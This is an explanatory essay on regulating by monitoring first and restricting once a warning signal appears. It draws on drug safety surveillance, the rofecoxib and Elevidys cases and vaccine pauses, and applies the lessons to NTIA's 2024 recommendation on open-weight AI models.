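# Precedents for regulating by monitoring first and restricting when a warning signal appears

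## What does it mean to monitor first and restrict when a signal appears?

Under a monitor-first approach, a regulator allows a product, activity or substance whose dangers are still uncertain, collects information about its effects, and restricts it if the signs of harm become strong enough. Drug agencies, chemical regulators and bank supervisors all work this way to some extent. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, recommended the same approach for powerful AI models that anyone can download. The older regimes offer evidence on whether warnings lead to restrictions and how long that takes.

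Releasing a product with monitoring and a reserved power to restrict it lies between two main alternatives. Under approval before release, nobody may sell or use the product until its developer has shown that it is safe enough. Testing then catches some harms before they reach the public, but it holds back useful products along with dangerous ones and misses effects that are too rare or too slow to appear in a trial. Under free release, the government sets no special conditions and leaves any harm to courts, insurers and customers. Under release with monitoring, people get the product at once and the regulator learns from its real use, but early users carry the risk while the evidence builds up. To restrict the product later, the regulator must make a case against something companies already sell and people already rely on.

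Regulators can also use the approaches in sequence. A new medicine generally needs approval before sale, and the drug agency keeps monitoring it afterwards. But monitoring always assumes that signs of harm will appear early enough and that a restriction will still work once they do.

### From indicator to restriction

A regulator first watches an indicator, a quantity or type of event that may show growing risk. Examples include reports of liver damage among people taking a medicine and the growth of bank lending. A signal is a change in an indicator, or a cluster of events, that suggests harm but does not yet prove it.

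European drug regulators define "signal" in much the same way. In the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), a safety signal is information suggesting a new and potentially causal link between a medicine and an event, with "sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". A signal opens an inquiry in which regulators validate and confirm it, decide how urgent it is and assess the evidence. The agency's safety committee may then recommend nothing beyond routine monitoring, ask the manufacturer for more data, or call for regulatory action such as a change to the product information.

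Regulators must make a yes-or-no decision to restrict from evidence of harm that usually grows gradually. The psychologist Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, described the threshold as the means of converting graded evidence into such a decision. In regulation, a threshold is the level of an indicator, or the standard of proof, at which the regulator is supposed to consider a restriction. It may be a number, such as 20 reports a year, or a legal phrase, such as "unreasonable risk".

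A trigger is the event or finding that leads to a restriction, so an indicator can cross a threshold without a trigger firing if the regulator looks at the evidence and does nothing. Other fields use the word a little differently. In *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011), a study of US land and wildlife agencies, a trigger is a commitment made in advance about what an agency will do if monitoring shows a particular result. Planners who work on adaptation to climate change call indicators "signposts" and thresholds "trigger values", as in *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*.

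### The three delays

Each stage takes time. The detection delay runs from the start of exposure or risk to the first recorded signal, the decision delay from that signal to the decision to restrict, and the implementation delay from that decision to the date the restriction takes effect.

An invented case shows how the delays add up. A company starts selling a new sleeping tablet on 1 March 2010. Ten thousand people begin taking it each month, and it injures the liver of one in every thousand, or ten people a month. Most doctors blame the injuries on alcohol or infection, and few report them. On 1 September 2012 the drug agency notices that it has received 20 reports within a year and records a signal. It asks the company for data, commissions a study, and on 1 March 2014 decides to withdraw the tablet. Pharmacies have until 1 June 2014 to stop selling it.

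| Delay | From | To | Length | People injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 March 2010 | 1 September 2012 | 30 months | 300 |
| Decision | 1 September 2012 | 1 March 2014 | 18 months | 180 |
| Implementation | 1 March 2014 | 1 June 2014 | 3 months | 30 |

Patients were at risk for 51 months, but counting from the first signal includes only the 21 months the agency took. Separating the detection delay from the decision delay also shows where a reform would help. Better reporting by doctors would shorten the detection delay, while a deadline for the agency would shorten only the decision delay.

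The economist Milton Friedman made a similar division in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), which deals with government action against booms and slumps. He separated the lags between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. His boundaries differ slightly from the ones above because his second lag includes much of the administrative work of putting a decision into force. Two of his observations apply well beyond economics. The first is that a government can recognize the need for action before it arises only if someone can forecast accurately, and he thought the record of economic forecasters gave little hope of that. The second is that the lag between recognition and action depends on the instrument. A central bank can buy or sell securities very promptly, whereas a tax change needs new forms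 and notice to taxpayers even when the government has settled its terms in advance.

### False alarms and misses

A regulator that watches for signals can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, it responds to a signal by imposing a restriction when the risk is absent or too small to justify one. In a miss, it fails to restrict something that causes real harm, or does so too late to prevent the harm.

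Suppose an agency follows 100 new medicines, of which 10 are dangerous, and withdraws any that reaches a threshold of 20 injury reports in a year. Six of the dangerous medicines reach the threshold, and so do 5 of the 90 safe ones, by coincidence or because the people taking them were already ill. The agency has 4 misses and 5 false alarms. If it lowers the threshold to 10 reports, 9 dangerous medicines and 25 safe ones reach it, which leaves 1 miss and 25 false alarms.

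The lower threshold avoids 3 misses and causes 20 extra false alarms. It is the better choice only if a miss does more than 20/3, or about 6.7, times as much damage as a false alarm. In general, if *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, the agency wants the threshold *t* with the smallest total cost:

*C(t) = F × (false alarms at t) + M × (misses at t)*

Lowering *t* increases the first term and reduces the second. Only a better indicator, such as a blood test that distinguishes damage caused by the tablet from damage caused by alcohol, can reduce both. If an indicator barely separates dangerous products from safe ones, no threshold gives an acceptable result, and the case for taking precautions from the start becomes stronger.

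Waiting for more evidence has much the same effect as raising the threshold. It spares some harmless products from restriction, but a correct decision that comes too late still counts as a miss. This matters most when the harm is irreversible.

Choosing a threshold is partly political, because a false alarm harms manufacturers and patients who do well on a medicine, while a missed signal harms the people the medicine injures. Nie and Schultz found this kind of conflict in the eight land and wildlife cases they examined. Several interest groups supported triggers in principle, and much of the controversy was over how cautiously agencies should set them.

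### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger obliges the regulator to act once an indicator crosses the threshold, while a discretionary trigger lets the regulator decide whether to act. The agency in the example above used an automatic trigger, so it withdrew 25 safe medicines under the lower threshold. With discretion, it could have examined all 34 medicines that reached 10 reports and tried to pick out the 9 dangerous ones. That would have prevented some false alarms, but the agency would have taken longer to decide and wrongly cleared some dangerous medicines.

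Friedman favoured automatic responses because he expected discretionary ones to come later, often so late that they would only do harm. Discretion also creates a problem of accountability. Nie and Schultz describe seeking it as one of the most universal biases of government agencies. Some of the triggers they studied were detailed and legally binding, but others were vague and only opened up a range of possible measures. They recommended enforceable triggers with timelines fixed in advance, and an explicit statement of who designs, interprets and pays for the monitoring.

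The main objection to automatic triggers is that the rule's writers may set the threshold at the wrong level and that companies can arrange their affairs to stay just below it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal to adapt international bank capital rules to AI, raises the second problem and favors thresholds that move with the pace of technical progress. A moving threshold is harder to evade but loses some of the predictability that makes a fixed rule attractive. Banking law provides some evidence on whether a legal duty to act makes regulators act.

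AI companies have adopted a voluntary version of this approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a predefined level of capability. For example, the developer would tighten security and limit access if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The company doing the monitoring would also be the one restricted.

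### Open model weights and the NTIA proposal

Model weights are the numbers in a trained AI model that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A hosted model, by contrast, runs on the servers of its developer or another company, which can observe what users do and cut off their access. The developer of an open-weight model gives up both powers. Users can remove its safeguards by training it further and then share the altered copy. Deleting the files from a website does not affect copies already downloaded, and NTIA pointed out that the French company Mistral AI had released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

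Governments and companies still have no common standard for deciding when an advanced model is suitable for open release, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release because monitoring open-weight models afterwards is difficult, whereas NTIA had more confidence in monitoring.

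NTIA published its report in July 2024, as requested in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and drew on 332 public comments. It considered three policies, which correspond roughly to the three general approaches: restricting the release of weights, monitoring while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. Restrictions might keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and rival states. But they would also slow research, make models harder for outsiders to inspect and perhaps drive developers abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept releasing similar models. A hands-off policy would burden developers least but leave the government poorly informed about emerging dangers. NTIA concluded that the evidence justified neither restrictions at that time nor a promise never to impose them. It added that a ban would cut off much of the evidence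 needed to settle the question.

The monitoring programme that NTIA recommended has three steps:

- Collect evidence, through research, audits and tests of both open and closed models, and by tracking indicators of particular risks.
- Evaluate the evidence, by comparing the indicators with thresholds and measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones.
- Act on the evaluation, by restricting access to models or by other means, such as controls on dangerous materials.

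For each risk, the government would keep a file with one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses. When an indicator reached its threshold, the government "should consider intervening". Intervention would be discretionary, and NTIA set a demanding test for it, which is that the marginal risks should substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. Marginal risks are those that open weights add to the risks of closed models and other existing technology.

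An appendix shows how such a file might look for the risk that AI helps someone to build a weapon. One indicator is how much training a person needs to build the weapon with the model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to no special training. The other is how easily that person can get the materials. A grid gives a suggested response for each combination of the two. If only people with a doctorate could succeed, using heavily regulated materials, the suggested response is to do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could succeed with materials from a specialist supplier under no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either certain classes of models or the materials. If an average person could succeed even with heavily regulated materials, the grid lists only restrictions on models. NTIA offered these values as an illustration and left the real ones to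 specialists.

Such thresholds can go out of date quickly. The executive order covered models with "tens of billions" of parameters (weights). NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, already outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on a number of tests, although only the older, larger model met the definition.

Because nobody can recall released weights, NTIA wanted the warning to come from closed models, which usually gain new capabilities first. The government could test them to learn what open models would soon be able to do. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and its appearing in open-weight models. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* cites one comment that put the runway at around a year and a half in 2024. In Friedman's terms, the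 runway gives the government a chance to make the first lag negative by recognising the danger in open models before it exists.

The government has to notice a dangerous capability, decide on a restriction and put it into force before an open-weight model with that capability is released. Suppose a closed model acquires the capability on 1 January and an open-weight model matches it on 1 October, leaving a runway of nine months. If the government needs two months to notice the capability, six to decide and four to put a restriction into force, the restriction takes effect three months after the weights are released. NTIA accepted that restrictions work best before release, and warned that without better research and monitoring, the evidence for them might emerge only after developers had built or released the models.

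It also conceded that Washington then lacked the means to watch for many of these risks or deal with them well. Much of the recommendation was therefore to build that capacity by hiring technical specialists, social scientists, lawyers and policy analysts, and securing access to the models they would need to test.

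## How do drug regulators spot a dangerous medicine, and how long do they take to remove it?

Medicines usually reach the market after trials on a few thousand people. If a medicine causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Many trials also exclude people with several illnesses. Once a medicine is on sale, many of a drug agency's early warnings are reports from people who suspect it has hurt someone.

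### Collecting reports of suspected harm

Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report a suspected reaction without proving that the medicine caused it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stores these reports in its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), and the European Medicines Agency runs a similar database called EudraVigilance. Manufacturers must by law pass on the cases they hear about. In the European Union, they have 15 days to report a serious case. The United States sets the same deadline for serious reactions that the product's label does not mention.

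Specialists call this system spontaneous reporting. It covers every medicine on sale and everyone who takes one, and it can pick up a reaction that nobody thought to look for. But the agency sees only what people send in. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, give reasons for under-reporting that include lack of time, forgetfulness, conflicts of interest and doubt about whether the medicine was to blame. Some doctors also do not know how to use the reporting system.

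The databases also don't record how many people take each medicine. Twenty reports of liver failure are alarming for a medicine with 10,000 users and much less so for one with 2 million. If doctors report only 6% of cases, those 20 reports represent about 330 cases, but the agency rarely knows the reporting rate for a particular medicine. Sales figures give a rough idea of how many people take it, but they don't show how old those people are, how long they have taken it or how many would have fallen ill anyway.

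### Comparing one medicine's reports with the rest

Statisticians work around the missing user count by comparing reports with other reports. They calculate what share of a medicine's reports concern a particular reaction, and divide it by the corresponding share for all other medicines. The result is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

*PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]*

An invented example supplies the four numbers:

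| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medicine | *a* = 20 | *b* = 180 | 200 |
| All other medicines | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury accounts for 10% of the new medicine's reports and 1% of the reports for other medicines, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 10. At the 1% rate, only 2 of the new medicine's 200 reports would have been of liver injury, rather than 20.

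Evans, Waller and Davis described the method in 2001 using British reports, and the cut-offs they proposed are still common. A medicine and a reaction count as a signal if there are at least three reports of the pair, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers depart from what chance alone would be likely to produce, and in the example it is about 160. EudraVigilance uses a similar measure to the PRR, the reporting odds ratio, which divides *a/b* by *c/d* and equals 11 in the example.

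The agency uses these cut-offs to decide what to examine, but nobody has to restrict a medicine that exceeds them. Evans and colleagues applied them to 15 new medicines and found 481 signals. About 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13% were probably effects of the patients' own illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation.

A high PRR does not prove that the medicine caused the harm, or even that its users face a higher risk. If doctors prescribe the new medicine mainly to people with hepatitis, many of its users will have liver trouble whatever they take. A news story about liver damage can also prompt doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored.

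The ratio also depends on a medicine's other side effects. Suppose two medicines each have 100,000 users and 20 reports of liver injury, but the first has 180 other reports and the second, which often causes nausea, has 1,980. If liver injury makes up 1% of reports for all other medicines, the PRR is 10 for the first and only 1 for the second, although users of both report liver injury at the same rate.

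A dangerous medicine can also go undetected when another medicine attracts many reports of the same harm. Suppose a scandal over an older medicine adds 5,000 reports of liver injury to the comparison group. Liver injury then makes up 6,000 of the group's 105,000 reports, or 5.7%. The new medicine hasn't changed, but its PRR drops from 10 to 1.75, which no longer counts as a signal.

Electronic health records can supply the missing users, because they show who received a prescription and what happened afterwards. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* (Coste, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tried this with antibiotics, using records from British general practices that cover about a fifth of the population. It compared how often patients developed a problem in the 30 days after a prescription with how often the same patients developed it at other times. This removes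 the influence of anything about the patients that stays constant. The paper then checked the results against 104 reactions that appear on the products' labels and 58 that do not.

Where there was enough data, the method detected 57% of the labelled reactions and wrongly flagged 23% of the others. Using amoxicillin, another antibiotic, as a comparison cut false signals to 11% but also cut correct detections to 18%. Rare harms remain hard to find even with a full count of users. Fewer than half of the 162 combinations had enough data, although more than 120,000 patients in the study had taken one of the two classes of antibiotic.

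The method did provide some early warnings. In records from 1997 and 1998, it flagged five reactions that were not yet on the labels, including tinnitus with erythromycin and an irregular heartbeat with clarithromycin. Two of the five, pneumonia and the skin infection cellulitis, are weaker evidence because doctors treat both with these antibiotics, so the infection may have led to the prescription.

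### What the FDA does with a signal

The FDA publishes a list of potential signals from FAERS every quarter. According to the FDA's *Archived Reports* page, the agency updates each list until it has acted on every item or decided that no action is necessary. The lists make it possible to count how often a signal leads to action.

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) covers the 603 signals that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, taking action on 322 (78%) and no action on 91. In 319 of those 322 cases, the action included a change to the product's label. The FDA issued a public safety warning for 59 signals, in most cases alongside a label change.

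The FDA usually acts on the signals it publishes, but mostly by giving doctors and patients more information. A label change may add a side effect to a long list, or it may stop a company from marketing the medicine to a whole group of patients. Only the more serious changes really restrict use. The 78% figure is also little help in judging how reliable the statistics are, because the FDA's reviewers discarded many weaker alerts before they published the lists.

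Dhodapkar and colleagues also asked whether outside research supported the FDA's decisions. They found relevant published studies for 57 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015. For 17 of these signals (30%), at least one study corroborated the FDA's action. Relevant assessments from Sentinel, the FDA's own system for studying medicines through insurance claims and health records, had been published for only four signals, and none supported the FDA's action.

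This does not mean that 70% of the decisions were false alarms, because about 70% of the publications identified were reports of single patients or small groups, which can rarely confirm a link, and the FDA may have had unpublished data from manufacturers. However, outsiders often cannot check whether a label change was justified. The FDA may accept that uncertainty because an unnecessary warning does much less harm than an unnecessary withdrawal.

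### How long withdrawals take

Safety problems have ended the sale of only around 2% of approved medicines since the 1960s in the developed countries where researchers have measured withdrawals. Onakpoya and colleagues searched drug agencies' records, reference books and medical journals for medicines that companies or governments had withdrawn because of side effects. They found 462, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason, and in 71% of cases the best evidence available before the withdrawal was reports of individual patients.

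The researchers recorded when each medicine went on sale, when someone first reported the side effect that later led to its withdrawal, and when a country first withdrew it. The median time from first report to first withdrawal was 6 years. For medicines launched after 1960 the median was 3 years, but a quarter of those took 8 years or more. Side effects of newer medicines were reported sooner, but earlier reports did not lead to faster withdrawals.

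Deaths did not guarantee a quick response either. An earlier study, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), covers 95 medicines withdrawn after deaths, 81 of them launched after 1950. Of those 81, companies or regulators withdrew 31 within a year of the first reported death, 12 in the second year, and the other 38 (47%) more than two years after it.

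Countries also reacted differently to the same evidence. Doctors reported the first death from the painkiller metamizole in 1952, but Norway and Sweden did not withdraw it until 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a revised label. Of the 462 medicines in the larger study, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 were withdrawn worldwide.

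A commentary on that study, *Drug safety*, groups the same 462 medicines by launch date and gives a more favourable picture:

| Launched | Medicines | Median years from launch to first report | Median years from first report to first withdrawal | Median years from launch to first withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | 187 | 20 | 16 | 37 |
| 1961–1975 | 131 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| 1976–1990 | 75 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
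| 1991–2013 | 69 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Some of the fall from 16 years to 1 is probably a real improvement, since many of the oldest medicines came into use before countries had agencies to monitor them. But the table exaggerates the change because it includes only medicines withdrawn by the end of 2013. Suppose a medicine went on sale in 2005, a doctor reported a side effect in 2007, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2017. The table would omit it, but would include a medicine launched in 1965 with the same ten-year delay. Leaving out slow withdrawals of recent medicines makes the median delay for the latest period look short.

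A fairer test would take all medicines with a serious reported side effect, including those still on sale, and count how many each generation of regulators withdrew within, say, five years. It would also allow for differences between the side effects, because an early report does not always justify an early withdrawal. Doctors can manage some reactions for decades with blood tests or lower doses.

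European reviews seem quicker still. Between July 2012 and December 2016, the EU withdrew, revoked or suspended the authorisations of 18 medicines for safety reasons. The median time from the start of the review to the decision was 204.5 days. Reviews became shorter over the period, but the medicines removed towards the end had been on sale for longer than those removed at the beginning.

These studies give such different figures largely because they start the clock at different points:

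| Medicines | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 462 withdrawn medicines | First report of the side effect | First withdrawal in any country | 6 years |
| Those launched after 1960 | First report of the side effect | First withdrawal in any country | 3 years |
| Those launched in 1991–2013 | First report of the side effect | First withdrawal in any country | 1 year |
| 18 medicines removed in the EU | Start of regulatory review | Regulatory decision | 204.5 days |

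The agency in the invented sleeping tablet example decided to withdraw the drug on 1 March 2014, 18 months after it recorded a signal. If a doctor had described one injured patient in a journal on 1 March 2011, and the agency had opened a formal review on 1 September 2013, Onakpoya and colleagues would count a delay of three years. A study of formal reviews would give six months. Neither figure matches the decision delay of 18 months. Counting from the first report includes time when nobody could reasonably have recognised a pattern, while counting from the review leaves out any time the agency spent deciding whether to open one.

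All these figures also leave out harmful medicines that are still on sale and those whose makers dropped them for commercial reasons before anyone proved the harm.

### Rofecoxib: four and a half years from signal to withdrawal

The painkiller rofecoxib, which the American company Merck sold as Vioxx, stayed on the market for years after a large trial produced a warning signal. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 weakens the protection of the stomach lining and can cause bleeding ulcers. Rofecoxib blocked mainly COX-2, so Merck expected it to be gentler on the stomach.

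There was already a theoretical reason to worry about heart risks, because drugs of this type reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, which helps prevent blood clots, but had little effect on thromboxane, which promotes them.

Merck tested rofecoxib's effect on the stomach in a trial called VIGOR. It involved 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, half of whom took naproxen and half 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. The results arrived in March 2000. Patients on rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach and bowel problems as those on naproxen, but 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with 4 in the naproxen group.

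VIGOR had no placebo group, so the result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as low doses of aspirin do. Merck favoured the second explanation and had some evidence for it. A 2001 pooled analysis by Merck researchers and outside colleagues found no excess of heart problems with rofecoxib compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. However, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference in VIGOR, and aspirin had prevented less than half in trials.

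The trial's published report, in November 2000, also made the difference look smaller because it included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an expression of concern about the missing three. The authors replied that those heart attacks had happened after the analysis's preset cut-off date.

**The label, 2001–2002.** An FDA advisory committee discussed the heart attacks in February 2001. That September the FDA sent Merck a warning letter accusing it of playing down the heart findings when promoting the drug. The FDA and Merck then negotiated over the label, and the VIGOR results were added in April 2002, more than two years after Merck had received them. The new text described the findings but left open what they meant, and the drug remained on sale.

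The answer came from APPROVe, a trial Merck was running to test whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel that sometimes become cancerous. Nobody had run a large trial designed mainly to settle whether the drug caused heart attacks. APPROVe compared 25 mg of rofecoxib a day with placebo in 2,586 people. Patients on rofecoxib had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events per 100 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year), against 0.78 on placebo. That is about seven extra events a year for every thousand people treated. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because nobody in the comparison group was taking it as part of the trial. The trial's safety board recommended stopping, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004.

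Counting from launch, the detection delay was about 10 months and the decision delay 54 months. The implementation delay was close to zero because Merck stopped selling the drug at once. Merck made the decision, and the FDA never ordered a withdrawal. This is common, as manufacturers initiated 28 of 40 worldwide withdrawals of medicines for safety reasons.

Researchers disagree about whether the evidence justified withdrawing rofecoxib earlier. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, Jüni and colleagues (2004) combined the trials in the order their results became available. They calculated that by the end of 2000 patients on rofecoxib already had 2.3 times the heart attack risk of the comparison groups, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They argued that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier. Merck objected to combining trials with different comparison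 drugs, because doing so assumed the answer to the question about naproxen. Jüni and colleagues addressed this in their analysis by comparing trials grouped by comparison drug, and found no clear sign that the choice of drug had changed the result.

### How many people did rofecoxib harm?

The estimates depend heavily on assumptions. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham et al., 2005) studied patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large health organisation in California. David Graham worked at the FDA and had criticised its handling of rofecoxib in testimony to a Senate committee. His team estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States while the drug was on sale. They applied the increase in risk seen in trials to the usual rate of heart disease and the number of people who had taken the drug, so small changes in the assumed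 risk add or remove tens of thousands of cases.

Merck's main counter-argument relied on its researchers' report that in the APPROVe trial the risk rose only after 18 months of treatment. Most patients took rofecoxib for much shorter periods, so if that were right, the true total would be far lower. In 2006 the company acknowledged that it had misdescribed the statistical test behind the 18-month claim, and the journal corrected the paper. The correction weakened Merck's objection but did not produce an agreed number.

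Experts can largely agree that a drug carries a risk and still split closely over whether that risk justifies a ban. After rofecoxib was shown to cause harm, FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 in February 2005 that it could return to the market, with restrictions, for patients who might still benefit. Merck did not bring it back.

### The powers Congress gave the FDA in 2007

Before 2007 the FDA could withdraw its approval of a dangerous medicine, but it usually could not order a company to change the label or run another trial once the medicine was on sale. It had to negotiate for these milder measures, and the company knew that withdrawal was drastic and slow.

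The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007 filled much of this gap. It allows the FDA to require new studies when a serious risk emerges, and to require safety programmes that limit, for example, who may prescribe a medicine. It also sets deadlines for label changes. Once the FDA notifies a company of new safety information, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is necessary. If they disagree, they normally have another 30 days to discuss the change. The FDA then has 15 days to order it, and the company has 15 days to comply. The whole process should take about three months, whereas the rofecoxib label changed 14 months after the advisory committee met.

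The act also required the FDA to build the surveillance system that became Sentinel and to publish its potential signals every quarter, which is why the lists that Dhodapkar and colleagues studied begin in 2008. The act set no number of reports at which the FDA must take action, and the deadlines start only when the agency decides that the new information belongs on the label.

The new powers also could not have removed the longest part of the rofecoxib delay. With them, the FDA could have ordered a trial in 2000 or 2001, but heart attacks are common among older people, and only a large trial lasting years could show that a drug was causing some of them. APPROVe began enrolling patients in 2000. A suitable trial might have given an answer somewhat sooner, but people would still have taken the drug in the meantime unless the FDA had restricted it before the evidence was complete.

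### Elevidys: a request to stop within weeks

The FDA moved much faster in 2025 over Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Duchenne is a rare inherited disease, mainly of boys, that wastes the muscles because the body cannot make the protein dystrophin. Elevidys uses a modified virus to deliver a gene for a shortened version of the protein. Patients receive it once, by infusion. The FDA first approved it in June 2023 and a year later gave full approval for patients aged four and over who could still walk. For patients who could not walk, it had only accelerated approval, which rests on early evidence and depends on later trials to confirm that the treatment works.

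Sarepta Therapeutics, the manufacturer of Elevidys, announced the first death from liver failure in March 2025 and another in June, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*. Both patients were boys who could not walk, and both went into hospital within two months of treatment. In June, Sarepta stopped supplying the therapy for patients who could not walk. On 24 June the FDA (2025) announced an investigation and said the deaths appeared to be related to the therapy. The label warned of serious liver injury but not of liver failure or death.

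A third patient, a 51-year-old man with another form of muscular dystrophy, had died after receiving a different, experimental Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus. His death became public on 17 July. The next day the FDA halted Sarepta's trials in his form of the disease and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys, including those for patients who could walk. The FDA announced that the company had refused.

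In a statement that evening, Sarepta (2025) said the data showed no new or changed safety signal in patients who could walk. The man who died had received a different product at a different dose, and the company had told the FDA about his liver failure on 20 June and his death on 3 July. It also complained that it had first learned from the media that the FDA might make the request. The FDA made its request 15 days after the company reported the death. That gap supports the view that publicity affected the timing, though the agency may also have needed the time to examine the case.

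The request was informal, so Sarepta could lawfully refuse it. The FDA can suspend the licence of a biological product that endangers health, but it must first find legal grounds. It did not need to use that power, because on 21 July Sarepta (2025) announced that it would pause all US shipments from the close of business the next day.

On 28 July, ten days after asking for a complete halt, the FDA recommended that patients who could walk should regain access to Elevidys. In the meantime the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil had become public, and the agency had concluded that the treatment did not cause it, according to *Sarepta to Resume ELEVIDYS Shipments to Ambulatory Patients* (2025) from the patient organisation Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (PPMD). Sarepta said it had entered the boy's case in the FDA's reporting database in June.

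But three other deaths had prompted the original request, and Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* notes that the FDA's announcement offered no new explanation of them. The article attributes the change partly to opposition from patients and their families, whose views the FDA said it would continue to take into account. Duchenne gets worse over time, and many families were willing to accept a serious risk for a chance of slowing it.

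The complete halt may have been a false alarm for patients who could walk, since none of the three deaths was in that group. But the FDA still considered them at some risk when it finished its review. On 14 November 2025 the FDA (2025) added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about liver failure. It also removed approval for patients who could not walk, and used its powers under the 2007 act to require a study of 200 patients, each followed for at least a year. The formal restriction came about eight months after the first death became public and almost five months after the FDA announced its investigation, but Sarepta's own pause had protected the patients at greatest risk since June.

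The danger of Elevidys was easier to recognise than that of rofecoxib. Liver failure is rare in boys, and it appeared within weeks of a single infusion, so two deaths were enough to raise strong suspicion. Heart attacks among older people with arthritis would have attracted little attention without a trial comparing patients who took rofecoxib with those who did not. But restricting Elevidys could not remove the risk for patients already treated, because a gene therapy cannot be undone after the infusion, whereas a patient can stop taking a painkiller.

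The restriction on Elevidys may not be permanent. Sarepta (2025) announced in November that the FDA had allowed a trial in about 25 patients who cannot walk, to test whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, protects their livers. In August, Sarepta (2026) expected to finish enrolling patients by the end of the year and to have 12-week results in the first quarter of 2027. The company has said that it and the FDA will review the data and then decide whether to resume sales for this group.

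## Why have vaccines been suspended within days on a handful of cases?

Vaccine regulators can sometimes act on far fewer cases than the FDA had for rofecoxib, because they often know how many doses people have received and how common the suspected illness is without the vaccine. In April 2021 US health agencies recommended suspending the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine after six cases of a rare type of blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses.

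Many serious reactions to vaccines, like those to Elevidys, appear within days or weeks, so a few cases of a rare illness stand out. Most recipients are healthy, so fewer of them have an existing disease that could explain a sudden illness. Regulators also accept less risk from a vaccine than from a treatment, because many recipients would never have caught the infection.

In the United States, the FDA licenses vaccines and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends who should get them, with advice from an outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The agencies can recommend a pause at once, without establishing legal grounds for withdrawing a licence. A pause is easy to reverse, so a false alarm does less harm and the agencies can act on weaker evidence.

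The US government had already stopped a mass vaccination campaign in 1976. It began vaccinating against swine flu on 1 October, expecting a pandemic that never came, and stopped on 16 December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary. About 45 million people had received the vaccine, which caused roughly one extra case per 100,000.

### Comparing observed cases with expected ones

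To judge whether a cluster is unusual, analysts estimate how many cases would have occurred without the vaccine:

*expected cases = people vaccinated × yearly rate of the illness × length of the risk period in years*

Suppose a million people receive a vaccine, and an illness normally affects 13 people per million each year. In the two weeks after vaccination, chance alone would produce 13 × 14/365, or about 0.5 cases. If cases occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them when *μ* are expected:

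*P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!*

With *μ* = 0.5, six or more cases would arise by chance only about 14 times in a million.

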